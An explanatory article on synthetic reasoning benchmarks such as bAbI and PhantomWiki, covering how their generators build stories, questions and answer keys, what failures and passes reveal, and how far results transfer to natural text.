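# Synthetic question-answering benchmarks for reasoning: what they can show and how far results transfer to natural language

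## What a synthetic reasoning test is, and why anyone would use one

A synthetic question-answering benchmark is a test of reasoning in which a computer program writes the stories, the questions and the correct answers. The program, called a generator, sets up a small imaginary world, describes it in short sentences that follow fixed patterns, and works out each answer from its own record of that world. Researchers use these tests to study whether a language-processing system can combine facts, and they keep the language plain so that the system is unlikely to fail because it can't understand the sentences. It is still unclear how well scores on such plain text predict how a system will handle ordinary writing.

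*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced the bAbI tasks, a well-known set of these tests. One sample story begins, "John is in the playground. John picked up the football." In a further sentence, which is irrelevant to the question, Bob goes to the kitchen. The question is "Where is the football?" and the answer is the playground. Answering it requires combining two facts, that John has the football and that John is in the playground. Each step in such a chain is called a hop, so this is a two-hop question.

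*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), by contrast, collected about 113,000 questions written by crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay. The workers saw paragraphs from Wikipedia and had to write questions that needed more than one of them to answer. In the paper's opening example, one paragraph is about an album by the rock band Malfunkshun and the other is about a later band, Mother Love Bone. The question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple", and the answer is Malfunkshun.

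In outline, this also takes two hops, finding the member and then the earlier band, but a reader has to do much more to complete them.

- The wording differs between question and text. The phrase "former band" appears nowhere in the paragraphs, which only have a parenthesis describing the singer Andrew Wood as "later of Mother Love Bone". The reader has to turn "later" around.
- Several expressions refer to one person ("lead singer Andrew Wood", "Frontman Andrew Wood", "Wood"), and "the band" means Malfunkshun in one paragraph and Mother Love Bone in the other.
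- Some of the necessary knowledge is not on the page, such as that a frontman is a member of a band.
- The facts still need chaining. The workers marked five separate sentences as support for the answer.

Suppose a model answers "Pearl Jam", a band that the first paragraph also mentions. It may have misread the parenthesis, confused Wood with the Pearl Jam musician who compiled the album, or found Wood correctly and then failed at the second hop. Any of these errors counts as one wrong answer. Averaging over many questions only partly helps, because models with different weaknesses can get the same score. If each question needs four abilities, a model that gets each ability right 90% of the time, independently, will answer about 66% of questions correctly. A model that is flawless at three of the abilities and gets the fourth right 66% of the time will have the same score, but the two models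 need quite different fixes.

Weston and colleagues made this complaint about the natural benchmarks of their day, meaning tests built on text or questions that people wrote, such as a collection of school science exams and a set of 660 stories with questions. They argued that every answer involved too many sub-tasks to show what a system could and could not do. They wanted simple tasks on which a system's success or failure would "unequivocally provide feedback on its capabilities". "Unequivocally" is probably too strong, since plain wording rules out only some explanations of a failure, but even that is useful. This is a question of construct validity, which means whether a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for language models, warns that a high score on a test without construct validity may be irrelevant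 or even misleading.

Correct answers on natural text are hard to interpret too. A model trained on most of Wikipedia may have memorized which band Andrew Wood sang in before Mother Love Bone. *PhantomWiki* (2025) avoids this problem by generating a new population of invented people on demand, with family ties, friendships and personal facts, and writing an encyclopedia-style article about each person, so the model can't have memorized the answers. *SynthWorlds* (2025) uses parallel sets of documents and tasks to separate reasoning from what the model already knows.

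A generator also lets a researcher change one thing at a time. In natural text, a longer chain of facts usually comes with a longer passage, and a drop in accuracy could be due to either. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) separates the two effects using newly generated stories in the style of StepGame, a synthetic benchmark of spatial descriptions. In one design, every story has ten statements, but the number that belong to the chain varies from one to ten. This let the researchers measure how long a chain their model, Von, could handle before its accuracy fell to a floor. That length was 4.4 with one pass through the model and 8.6 with four. However, when they generated a replica of StepGame's own test set, matched for story length, chain length and mix of answers, it was 1.4 to 3.9 points easier than the original, so something they had not matched also affected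 difficulty.

### Learning the test and taking it

A benchmark is a set of questions, with an answer key and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare systems. Many benchmarks are split into training data, which a model learns from, and test data, which are questions of the same kind that the model has not seen. Each bAbI task has 1,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing, and Weston and colleagues intended the training questions to contain whatever common sense the test would require.

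That made sense for systems trained from scratch. A pretrained model has already learned from a large body of general text, and it may be tested without any training on the benchmark, given only a few worked examples or none. A bad score today is therefore usually evidence against one particular finished model, whereas in 2015 it was mainly evidence against a method of learning.

Researchers can train a pretrained model further on synthetic questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes its own solutions, a program compares each final answer with the answer key, and training makes the successful kinds of solution more likely. Nobody has to write example solutions or grade the intermediate steps. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026)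 used reinforcement learning with four question generators. For three of them, the model earned a reward only if its answer exactly matched the key. For PhantomWiki, where a question can have several correct answers, it could earn partial credit. Generators suit reinforcement learning because they supply unlimited questions and keys at almost no cost.

### Rules or a language model as the author

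Researchers use "synthetic" both for questions generated by rules, which are the subject here, and for questions that a language model writes on request. The model-written questions read much more like human writing, but no procedure guarantees that they make sense or that their answers are correct.

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, measured how often model-written questions are sound. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write new questions in the style of two natural benchmarks, CondaQA (about the implications of negated statements) and DROP (about quantities). They revised their instructions over several rounds and had the model write eight candidates per passage, then filter out the bad ones. Of the final questions sampled, 72.8% for CondaQA and 88.7% for DROP met the guidelines for human writers. A question could fail by being off target,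 so the failure rates are not rates of wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and a newer one would presumably do better, though someone would still have to check. The researchers also had the model edit passages and questions slightly, in ways that should change the answer. The models under test did worse on edits made by people, and they ranked in a different order.

Another problem is that a test can favour the model that wrote it, and better models may not fix this. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports this bias in experiments mainly on machine translation. When the same model also did the grading, the bias was strong enough that each model came first in its own ranking.

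Rules avoid that particular bias, but the computation can still be wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audited a benchmark of medical score calculations and flagged problems in 40 of the 55 kinds of calculation in the test set. In one example, GPT-4 had apparently mistaken a hemoglobin value for albumin when extracting figures. In another, ordinary Python code counted one component of the Glasgow Coma Scale twice. Any generator can contain a bug like the second one, and it will corrupt every answer computed with the faulty code.

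Some tests combine rule-based generation with text written by a language model. In *RECON* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, rules determine the evidence, the contradictions and the true answers, and a language model only turns them into prose. This makes the wording more natural, but the answer key is correct only if the prose still states the intended facts, so the makers check all the output before release.

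### Toy problems before bAbI

Artificial problems are much older than language models. Weston and colleagues trace the tradition back to XOR, a problem from the 1960s debate over neural networks. The output should be "true" when exactly one of two inputs is true, which the simplest kind of network cannot compute. Nobody needed XOR solved for its own sake, but it was useful because researchers could see this limitation from just four possible inputs.

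SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, is the famous example of an artificial world in language research. A person typed English sentences, and the program moved toy blocks about on a simulated table and answered questions about them. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, started from the belief that a computer cannot deal reasonably with language unless it "understands" the subject under discussion. SHRDLU was not a test, but its design rests on a view that bears directly on synthetic tests. Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, held that "it is impossible to isolate one aspect of language from the others". For example, grammar, meaning and knowledge of the world all help to settle what a pronoun refers to. No program could have all of a person's knowledge, so Winograd made the world small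 and kept the language fairly rich. The program could follow nested clauses, and when a user asked how many things were "on top of" green cubes, it asked whether that meant directly on the surface or anywhere above.

One danger of small problems, according to the same essay, is that a program may succeed because its author chose the problem carefully. Winograd described SHRDLU similarly in a 1991 interview, saying that its published dialogue came from careful line-by-line work and that the program had only "some probability" of answering a question from outside that dialogue.

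Facebook's AI laboratory released the twenty bAbI tasks in 2015. One of them, on the positions of coloured shapes, covers part of what SHRDLU did. Weston and colleagues shrank the world as Winograd had, but they also limited the language to about 150 words and designed each task to test a single skill. Testing skills separately is close to the opposite of Winograd's approach. If Winograd was right that the parts of language cannot be separated, a model could do well on every isolated skill and still fail on a real text that requires all of them together. The bAbI team called their tasks "not a substitute for real data" and wanted any method that succeeded on them to be shown to work on real text as well. The tasks remain in use, for instance in *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025), which notes that their limited vocabulary and cast of characters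 may limit generalization.

### Three meanings of "transfer"

People who ask whether synthetic test results transfer to natural language may want to know any of three things. Someone who plans to use a model wants to know whether its score will hold when the wording becomes natural. Someone choosing between models wants to know whether the best model on the synthetic test is also the best on the natural one, even if scores are lower. Someone building a model wants to know whether training on synthetic questions will improve its answers about natural text.

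This example has three imaginary models and one set of generated problems, which people then rewrite in natural prose without changing the answers. The percentages of correct answers are invented.

| Model | Generated wording | Natural wording |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 70 |
| B | 85 | 60 |
| C | 75 | 50 |
| C after training on generated questions | 96 | 51 |

Scores do not transfer here, since every model loses 25 points. Rankings transfer perfectly if C has had no extra training. Researchers usually measure this agreement, which they call concurrence, with a correlation that is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. The training gain does not transfer, since C improves by 21 points on the generated wording but by only one point on the natural wording. The training also spoils the rankings, because C now comes first on one test and last on the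 other. So a synthetic test that has ranked models well in the past can stop doing so once somebody trains a model on it.

If the three models scored 81, 80 and 79 on the generated wording and 79, 80 and 81 on the natural wording, each score would change by at most two points, but the ranking would reverse. If training raised B's score from 85 to 97 on the generated wording and from 60 to 70 on the natural wording, most of the gain would carry over, but the gap between the two scores would widen from 25 points to 27.

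Such splits also occur in real results. Kabra and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on generated arithmetic problems steeply raised two small models' scores on such problems but barely changed their scores on HotpotQA. Rankings can differ between tasks even when the test material comes from a single generator. In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) gave 25 frontier models generated stories that each conceal a puzzle. One model ranked second at recovering the facts of the story but fourteenth when it had to find and solve the puzzle without being told the question. Agreement between two versions of a test may also mean little if neither predicts performance on other tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares commonsense benchmarks with reworked versions, which mostly kept the order of the models but were not much better at predicting performance on other tasks.

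## How a program writes the story, the question and the answer

The program behind the bAbI tasks works much like a text adventure game, in which a player types commands such as "get lamp" and the computer keeps track of where everything is. In bAbI, the program itself picks the commands, carries them out in an imaginary world and rewrites them as English sentences. Three members of the bAbI team had built a simpler version of this simulator for *Memory Networks* (2014), a paper about a neural network that stores and retrieves sentences. Weston and colleagues then extended it to produce all twenty tasks.

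### From commands to a story

The simulated world contains people, places and objects, each with a few stored properties. A person has a location, may be carrying things, and may be hungry, thirsty or tired. An object can have a size and a colour, and may be edible. A place has neighbours, such as the place to its east.

People in this world can go to a place, get an object, drop it, put it in or on something else, or give it to somebody. Constraints prevent them from picking up what someone else is holding, dropping what they don't have, or walking to a place that doesn't connect to the one they are in. Unless a person has a rule to follow, such as looking for food when hungry, the program chooses at random from the allowed actions. Each task uses only the commands it needs. Task 1, which asks where people are, uses only "go", and task 2, which asks where objects are, adds "get" and "drop".

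Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2015) give one short story both as commands and as text in *Memory Networks*, the slides of a talk on the earlier paper. The last three columns below show the state of the world after each command.

| Command | Sentence | Antoine is in | The milk is in | Antoine is carrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (none) | somewhere else | kitchen | nothing |
| antoine go kitchen | Antoine went to the kitchen. | kitchen | kitchen | nothing |
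| antoine get milk | Antoine picked up the milk. | kitchen | kitchen | milk |
| antoine go office | Antoine travelled to the office. | office | office | milk |
| antoine drop milk | Antoine left the milk there. | office | office | nothing |
| antoine go bathroom | Antoine went to the bathroom. | bathroom | office | nothing |

The program next writes the question "Where is the milk now?" and looks up the milk's location, which is the office, without interpreting any sentences. A reader has to combine two sentences, which say that Antoine travelled to the office and that he left the milk there. Someone who remembers only that Antoine had the milk, and then looks for Antoine, will answer "bathroom". Someone who stops at the place where Antoine picked it up will answer "kitchen".

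To write a fair question, the program needs to track what a reader could know as well as the state of the world. The milk is in the kitchen from the start, but a reader can't know that until Antoine picks it up. The published code records what a reader could have worked out so far, and from which lines. The line numbers given with each answer in the released data come from this record.

Smerity's blog post *Question answering on the Facebook bAbi dataset using recurrent neural networks* reprints a story of this kind. Mary grabs a football in line 2, moves to the garden in line 5 and goes to the office in line 6. The question is where the football is, and the answer in the data file is "office 2 6". Three of the other lines are about John and Sandra and don't matter. Line 5 is more likely to mislead, because it is about Mary but is out of date by the time of the question. The wording of line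 2 is also a little odd, because Mary grabs the football "there" although no earlier line has placed her anywhere, and the word can only refer to the bedroom, where John went. The answer is still correct, because it depends on Mary's last move.

The simulator in *Memory Networks* based each question on a sentence picked at random from the last few in the story, up to five back in the harder setting. If the sentence mentioned only a person, the question was where that person is or where they were before. If it mentioned an object, the question was where the object is. The facts needed for the answer could be much further back than that sentence. According to the talk slides, a model had to keep 9 sentences in memory on average in the harder setting, and 65 in the worst case.

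The program turns commands into English using a short list of sentence templates and synonyms. "Get" becomes "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took", and "drop" becomes "dropped", "left", "discarded" or "put down". The program treats the words in each list as exact equivalents, but in ordinary English their meanings differ. In one sample story, Joe discards the milk, and the correct answer to "Where is the milk now?" is the kitchen, although a reader could reasonably take "discarded" to mean that he threw it away.

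A generated task can use very little language. In *Deconstructing bAbI Task 1*, the blogger thomlake found that the released version of the first task has a vocabulary of 19 words. Its statements combine four people, six places and five templates ("went to", "moved to", "journeyed to" and so on), which makes 120 possible statements. Since the five templates all mean the same thing, these express only 24 different facts.

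### One skill per task

Weston and colleagues based the design of bAbI on software testing. Programmers often test each small part of a program separately, so they know where to look when a test fails, and then test the parts together. Each bAbI task is meant to be like one of the small tests, as simple and as independent of the other tasks as possible. The six examples below, with shortened stories, illustrate the range of the twenty tasks.

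| Task | Story | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Two-argument relations | The bedroom is north of the bathroom, and the office is north of the bedroom. | What is the bedroom north of? | bathroom |
| 7. Counting | Daniel picks up a football and drops it, then takes some milk and an apple. | How many objects is Daniel holding? | two |
| 10. Indefinite knowledge | John is either in the classroom or the playground. | Is John in the classroom? | maybe |
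| 13. Compound coreference | Daniel and Sandra go to the office, and "they" go on to the garden. Sandra then leaves with John. | Where is Daniel? | garden |
| 16. Basic induction | Lily is a swan, and Lily is white. Greg is a swan too. | What color is Greg? | white |
| 19. Path finding | The den is east of the hallway, and the kitchen is north of the hallway. | How do you go from den to kitchen? | west, north |

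Task 4 tests whether a system uses word order. Its other question, "What is north of the bedroom?", contains the same words as the one in the table, but the answer is the office. A system that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words can't get both right.

The "maybe" answer in task 10 shows why the program must track what a reader knows. In the simulated world John is in one particular room, so looking up his location could only give "yes" or "no". "Maybe" is correct because the reader knows only that John is in one of two rooms. If the question is whether he is in the office, the answer is "no", because the office is not one of those two rooms.

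Nothing in the story for task 16 guarantees that Greg is white, and by the standard of task 10 a careful reader could defend "maybe". In an earlier version of their paper, Weston and colleagues acknowledged that a conclusion reached by induction may be false, and noted that they can control this in the simulation. A system trained on task 16 will learn from the training questions that it should guess. A pretrained model given no examples has to infer which convention the test follows, which isn't the skill the task is supposed to measure.

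The tasks are not fully independent, and Weston and colleagues list some of the dependencies. Task 6 tests the ability to answer plain yes/no questions, which a system also needs for the negation task ("Fred is no longer in the office") and the task on the positions of coloured shapes. The task on sizes, which asks for instance whether a box will fit in a suitcase, requires both yes/no answers and the chaining of three facts. A model that fails on sizes may therefore lack one of these skills rather than the ability to reason about size, and its results on the simpler tasks can help show which.

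### What the simple language leaves out

Compared with a newspaper article or a novel, bAbI lacks a great deal, most of it by design.

- The vocabulary is about 150 words, and a task typically has four people, six places and three objects.
- Sentences are short and contain little nesting. There is nothing like "the football that John, who had just left the kitchen, was carrying".
- The stories contain no noise. Every statement is true and nobody misremembers anything, so a person who can read the language can in principle answer every question correctly.
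- Answers are a single word or a list of words, which a program can mark as right or wrong. Nobody has to decide whether a paraphrase is close enough.
- No outside knowledge is necessary. In task 20, Daniel is hungry and the question is where Daniel goes. The answer is the kitchen, and a system can learn from other stories in the training data that hungry people go there.

Pronouns are a partial exception. The 2014 simulator had none, but bAbI has tasks devoted to them. In the simplest of these, "he" or "she" always refers to the person mentioned most recently. The published code can also add pronouns to other stories about people moving around, as often as the user wants. This lets a researcher put back one difficulty of real language at a time, but the pronouns still follow a fixed rule. In real text, a reader may need the meaning of the whole passage to decide who "he" is.

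### The same tasks in Hindi and in scrambled English

Outside knowledge can help even when it isn't necessary. A system that already knows what "kitchen" and "hungry" mean has an advantage on task 20. To expose this kind of help, Weston and colleagues also released the tasks in Hindi and in an unreadable form of English.

The unreadable version swaps letters of the alphabet for one another, in the same way throughout. "John is in the playground" becomes "Sbdm ip im vdu yonrckblms", and "playground" is "yonrckblms" wherever it occurs. The word order, the links between sentences and the correct answers stay the same, though the answers are also in the scrambled spelling. Existing tools for analysing English grammar become useless, as does any knowledge about playgrounds, so the learner has to learn the language from the examples alone.

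According to Weston and colleagues, a good learning method should get similar scores on the English, Hindi and scrambled English versions. A system that does much better in English is probably relying on outside resources, such as a grammar tool or facts from other text. The Hindi version is also useful because Hindi has its own grammar and word order. A method could do equally well on English and scrambled English and still depend on where English puts its verbs.

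However, equal scores would not prove that a system reasons. Suppose the right answer in some task is usually the last place mentioned. A system that has learned this shortcut will do just as well when that place is called "yonrckblms", because scrambling the letters preserves every pattern in the data, including unintended ones.

The comparison also means something different for a pretrained model, which was trained on a lot of English but no text in this scramble. If it does worse on the scrambled tasks, it may have relied on its knowledge of the world, or it may handle unfamiliar strings of letters poorly. The gap still shows, unsurprisingly, that its English score depends partly on its knowledge of English.

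### PhantomWiki: inventing a population

*PhantomWiki* follows the same basic plan as bAbI, but its worlds are much larger. The model gets a collection of articles instead of one short story, and the facts needed to answer a single question are spread over several of them.

The generator starts with family trees. It repeatedly picks a person and adds a parent or a child, within limits on the number of children and the depth of the tree, until the population reaches the size the user asked for. Then it makes each pair of people friends with a fixed probability. First names depend on gender and surnames on the family tree, which allows for about 15 million full names. Dates of birth have to fit the family relations. The generator also randomly assigns each person a job from a list of over 300 and a hobby from a list of over 600.

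Templates turn all this into an article of about 160 tokens per person (a token is a word or part of a word). The sentences are as plain as bAbI's: "The occupation of Stacia Toombs is actuary." The details can defy common sense, as with an associate professor in the sample world who was born in the year 958. PhantomWiki also tried having a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, write the articles, but went back to templates after finding factual errors in the results.

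A context-free grammar produces the questions. This is a set of rewriting rules that begins with a symbol for the whole question and replaces symbols until only words are left. A question from the sample world can serve as an illustration:

1. What is [attribute of a person]?
2. What is the [attribute] of [person]?
3. What is the [attribute] of the [relation] of [person]?
4. What is the [attribute] of the [relation] of the [relation] of [name]?
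5. What is the occupation of the sister of the grandmother of Virgil Hackworth?

The rule that replaces "[person]" with "the [relation] of [person]" can apply to its own output, so the chain of relations can be as long as the user wants. Other rules produce questions that involve counting ("How many brothers does David have?") or that identify a person by a fact about them ("the person whose hobby is birdwatching").

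Along with each question, the grammar builds a matching query in Prolog, a logic programming language. The Prolog program holds every fact about the world and a set of rules that define the more distant relations. The rule for nephews is `nephew(X, Y) :- sibling(X, A), son(A, Y)`, which means that Y is a nephew of X if X has a sibling A and A has a son Y. Prolog returns a complete list of the people who fit the query. Because a person can have several nephews, the score for each question, called F1, combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that the model found.

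The model under test receives only the articles, not the Prolog program or the family trees. To answer the question about Virgil Hackworth, it must go from one article to the next.

| Article | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Virgil Hackworth | The parents are Ricardo and Vicki Hackworth. |
| Vicki Hackworth | The mother is Shelli Beltran. |
| Shelli Beltran | The sister is Stacia Toombs. |
| Stacia Toombs | The occupation is actuary. |

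There is also a dead end, since Virgil might have had a second grandmother through Ricardo, but this world has no mother for Ricardo.

### Setting the number of hops

The question about Virgil contains only two relations and one attribute, but answering it takes four articles because articles list only close relations, such as parents, siblings, children and spouses. "Grandmother" appears in none of them, so the model has to interpret it as a parent's mother, which takes two steps to find. "Nephew" also takes two steps, and "second cousin" takes five.

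A user can therefore make questions harder in two ways, by letting the grammar build longer chains or by filling the slots with more distant relations. At the depth of 20 used in the paper's experiments, the grammar produces 50 question templates, the longest of which links eight relations. The generator calculates how many steps each finished question needs, so a researcher can plot scores against that number.

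Questions about more distant relations, however, also test knowledge of kinship terms, because a model may fail on "second cousin" if it doesn't know exactly what one is. Kabra and colleagues, who used PhantomWiki to train models, avoided this by allowing only immediate family and friends. They also dropped the counting questions. With these restrictions, a question of difficulty 5 requires exactly five articles, and the hops are all similar. Their questions ranged from one hop to nine.

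The number of people is a separate setting. Adding people creates more articles to search, but the chain of facts for a given question needn't get longer. The PhantomWiki team tested four models in early 2025. With all the articles for 50 people in the prompt, scores were nearly perfect on the easiest questions and close to zero on those needing around 15 steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given worked examples, averaged 51% in worlds of 50 people and 41% in worlds of 500. The models are old now, but the results confirm that both settings change the difficulty.

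### Why a new world protects against memorized answers

Changing a fact in a text is one way to test whether a model reads facts from the text or remembers them from training. But one change can require others, so it is easier to invent all the people. *PhantomWiki* gives the example of moving Mozart's birth to 2025, which would also require an edit to Beethoven's article because the two might have met in 1787.

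All the random choices in a PhantomWiki world depend on a seed, a number that the user supplies. Changing the seed gives different names, families, friendships, jobs and hobbies, and so different answers. Any two people either are friends or aren't, so *n* people allow 2<sup>n(n−1)/2</sup> different friendship networks. For just 25 people that is 2<sup>300</sup>, a number with 91 digits, without counting differences in jobs or hobbies. A world of 100 people with its articles and questions takes about a second to generate, and one of 100,000 takes about six minutes on an ordinary processor.

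A tester can therefore create the world after the model has finished training, so the answers cannot have been in its training data. A fixed set of test files doesn't guarantee this. The bAbI files have been public since 2015, and the training data of models that learn from large parts of the internet may well include them, along with the answers.

The protection works only if people use it. The PhantomWiki team has posted ready-made worlds online, generated with seeds 1, 2 and 3, and the sample command in *PhantomWiki*'s instructions also uses seed 1. Anyone who copies that command or downloads the posted files may be testing a model on a world that was already public when the model was trained. The team has left experiments on how well the method resists leaks to future work.

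Each new PhantomWiki world has new facts but the same article templates, question grammar and definitions of the relations, and a model trained on many worlds will have learned all of these. Kabra and colleagues generated 34 worlds, trained models on 31 and kept three for testing. Good scores on those three can't come from remembered answers, but they could come partly from familiarity with the format.

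## What a failure shows and what a pass does not

Weston and colleagues described the bAbI tasks as prerequisites. In their view a system that can't solve them can't fully understand text, but solving them isn't enough. If a learner fails on one of the tasks, they wrote, "there are likely real-world tasks that it will fail on too", namely tasks that need the same kind of reasoning. For a skill such as chaining two facts, the argument has these steps:

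1. One of the bAbI tasks requires this skill and almost nothing else.
2. A system that fails the task therefore lacks the skill.
3. Some real tasks also require the skill.
4. The system will therefore probably fail at those real tasks.

Failing one of these tasks shows a gap in a learner's reasoning, but a learner that solves them all "is not necessarily close to full reasoning", as Weston and colleagues put it. Similarly, someone who can't read a number plate across the road shouldn't drive, but being able to read one isn't enough to get a licence.

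Some real tasks clearly require the skills in bAbI, since people constantly keep track of where things are and whom "she" refers to. But a model can often get around a missing skill when it works with real text. If it can't chain two facts, it may remember the answer from training, or another paragraph of the text may state the conclusion. So failing a bAbI task predicts failure only on real tasks that can't be done without the skill, which are fewer than the tasks where the skill would help.

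The riskier step is the one from a failed task to a missing skill, because a system can fail for other reasons.

### The 2015 results

Weston and colleagues trained several kinds of system on each task's 1,000 training questions. They counted 95% accuracy on the test questions as a pass, and acknowledged that both numbers were arbitrary.

| System | How it works | Mean accuracy | Tasks passed (of 20) |
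|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram classifier | Uses short runs of words from sentences that share a word with the question | 34% | 0 |
| LSTM | A neural network that reads the story word by word and keeps a running summary | 49% | 0 |
| Original memory network | Looks up two relevant sentences, then picks a one-word answer | 75% | 7 |
| Structured SVM | Picks up to three sentences with the help of existing tools for pronouns and grammar | 79% | 11 |
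| Best memory network | Adds three improvements to the original | 93% | 16 |

The LSTM learned from questions and answers alone, whereas the memory networks and the SVM also learned from a list of the sentences that supported each training answer. Weston and colleagues considered this much more supervision than is usually available. The extra supervision probably explains some of the gap between 49% and 93%.

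The best memory network failed four tasks, scoring 91% on lists, 85% on counting, 65% on positional reasoning and 36% on path finding. The 65% is only about 15 points above chance, because the positional questions have yes/no answers. Weston and colleagues thought that positional reasoning and path finding need a general search procedure, which none of their systems had. The network still failed both tasks with ten times as much training data, which fits that explanation.

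### Why one network failed at yes/no questions

The original memory network scored 100% on questions about where a person is, but 47% on yes/no questions such as "Is John in the playground?" Both kinds of question need just one sentence from the story. The network could evidently find the sentence about John and extract the place from it, yet it did no better than guessing on the yes/no questions.

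Weston and colleagues had not expected this failure. In hindsight they traced it to the network's linear scoring of possible answers. Each word in the question and in the supporting sentence adds a fixed amount to the score of each answer, regardless of the other words. Four small cases show why such a network can't learn the task.

| Supporting sentence | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
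| John moved to the playground. | Is John in the playground? | yes |
| John moved to the hallway. | Is John in the hallway? | yes |
| John moved to the playground. | Is John in the hallway? | no |
| John moved to the hallway. | Is John in the playground? | no |

Let *s<sub>p</sub>* and *s<sub>h</sub>* be the amounts that "playground" and "hallway" add in favour of "yes" when they occur in the sentence, and *q<sub>p</sub>* and *q<sub>h</sub>* the amounts they add when they occur in the question. A positive total gives "yes" and a negative total gives "no". The two "yes" cases require

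*s<sub>p</sub>* + *q<sub>p</sub>* > 0 and *s<sub>h</sub>* + *q<sub>h</sub>* > 0,

and the two "no" cases require

*s<sub>p</sub>* + *q<sub>h</sub>* < 0 and *s<sub>h</sub>* + *q<sub>p</sub>* < 0.

Added together, the "yes" conditions require the sum of all four amounts to be positive, and the "no" conditions require the same sum to be negative. No set of numbers can satisfy both, so no amount of training will help. The remaining words are the same in all four cases, so they shift every total equally and don't remove the contradiction. This is essentially the XOR problem from the 1960s. The question "Where is John?" doesn't cause this difficulty, because "playground" in the sentence can add to the score of the answer "playground".

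The remedy was to add a small nonlinear neural network to the scoring, so that the effect of one word could depend on another. Weston and colleagues tested this separately from another improvement, which captures word order by using runs of up to three words. They added each to a version of the question-answering network that could look up as many sentences as a question required.

| Task | Original | Flexible lookups | Plus word order | Plus nonlinear scoring | All three |
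|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is a person? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Yes/no questions | 47 | 52 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Indefinite knowledge ("maybe") | 59 | 57 | 54 | 97 | 98 |
| Two-argument relations ("north of") | 71 | 69 | 100 | 73 | 100 |

Nonlinear scoring fixed the yes/no questions and the "maybe" questions, which require the same kind of match between question and sentence. It did little for the questions about what is north of what, where word order is the problem. Adding word order helped with those questions but did little for the yes/no and "maybe" questions. This contrast makes the diagnosis convincing, and the tasks were designed to give this sort of feedback.

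The diagnosis also depended on knowing exactly what the network could compute. Nobody can do the same algebra for a pretrained model with billions of parameters, so explaining a score of 47% from such a model would take further investigation.

### Other reasons for a failure

A system may fail a task because it had too little training. The best memory network reached 95% on lists with 5,000 training questions and on counting with 10,000, so it failed those tasks only because of the limit of 1,000. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) lists a more extreme case, a 2017 system called the query-reduction network. When its training questions per task increased from 1,000 to 10,000, its score rose from 47% to 100% on basic induction and from 21% to 99.9% on path finding. It failed at first because it learned slowly,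 whereas the memory network failed on yes/no questions because it could not learn the task at all. A single test score doesn't show which of these is the cause.

A model can also fail because of the form its answer must take. The original memory network could produce only one word, so it was bound to score 0% on path finding, where the answer is a list of directions. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of pretrained models, gives credit on bAbI only when an answer matches the key exactly. The key for path finding contained abbreviations such as "n, w", which the researchers replaced with "north west" before testing. Without that change, a model could have been marked wrong for spelling out the right path. An answer of "2" would also be marked wrong if the key had "two".

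It also matters whether a model may write out its reasoning before it answers. Yang, Ishay and Lee gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 a few sample questions with answers, then tested it again with the relevant reasoning added to each sample. With the reasoning added, GPT-3's score rose from 57% to 95% on basic deduction and from 40% to 54% on three-fact questions, but fell slightly on counting, from 91% to 89%. Someone who saw only the 57% might have concluded that GPT-3 couldn't make simple deductions.

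The answer key may also be wrong. In another experiment, Yang, Ishay and Lee had GPT-3 translate the sentences into logical facts and left the reasoning to a logic program with rules written by people. The system's answers differed from bAbI's key on only two of about 20,000 test questions, and both questions were ambiguous. In one, Bill gives Mary a football and later an apple. The question is "What did Bill give to Mary?" The key has "football", and the system answered "apple". Two bad questions hardly affect a 95% pass mark, but they matter when the best systems differ by a tenth of a point. The same method found 16 errors in CLUTRR, a synthetic benchmark about family relations, and StepGame has had faulty sentence templates, which the next section covers.

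The experiment also supports the claim that the tasks require little besides reasoning. On its own, GPT-3 averaged 80% over the twenty tasks and scored only 21% on path finding. With the logic program, it averaged 99.99% and got every path right. The logic program needed correct translations to reach the right answers, so GPT-3 must have interpreted nearly all the sentences correctly, and its errors when working alone came mostly from combining the facts. The researchers did help GPT-3 with the reading by supplying sample translations and usually giving it one sentence at a time. Even so, this is good evidence that bAbI's wording is plain enough to largely rule out misreading as an explanation for failure.

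### Passing without the reasoning

A high score can mislead if the test data contain shortcuts, patterns that lead to correct answers without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) tested bAbI for shortcuts by training a later type of memory network on stories paired with random questions, which made the question useless, and on questions paired with random stories.

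On the task about sizes, the network scored 91% when given only the question and 93% when given the story as well. Presumably the same objects appear across stories in the same order of size, so a model can learn that a cupboard never fits in a box. It can then answer without chaining the facts in a particular story, even though the task was supposed to test that skill.

With the story but no usable question, the network scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks. It got 86% of the two-fact questions right, and on three-fact questions it did better without the question (60%) than with it (39%). These results are harder to interpret because a model that guesses the question may still have to reason about the story. If only one object moves, most questions will be about that object, but the model may still have to work out where it ended up. The scores do show that many questions add little to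 the story, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model has related the question to the story.

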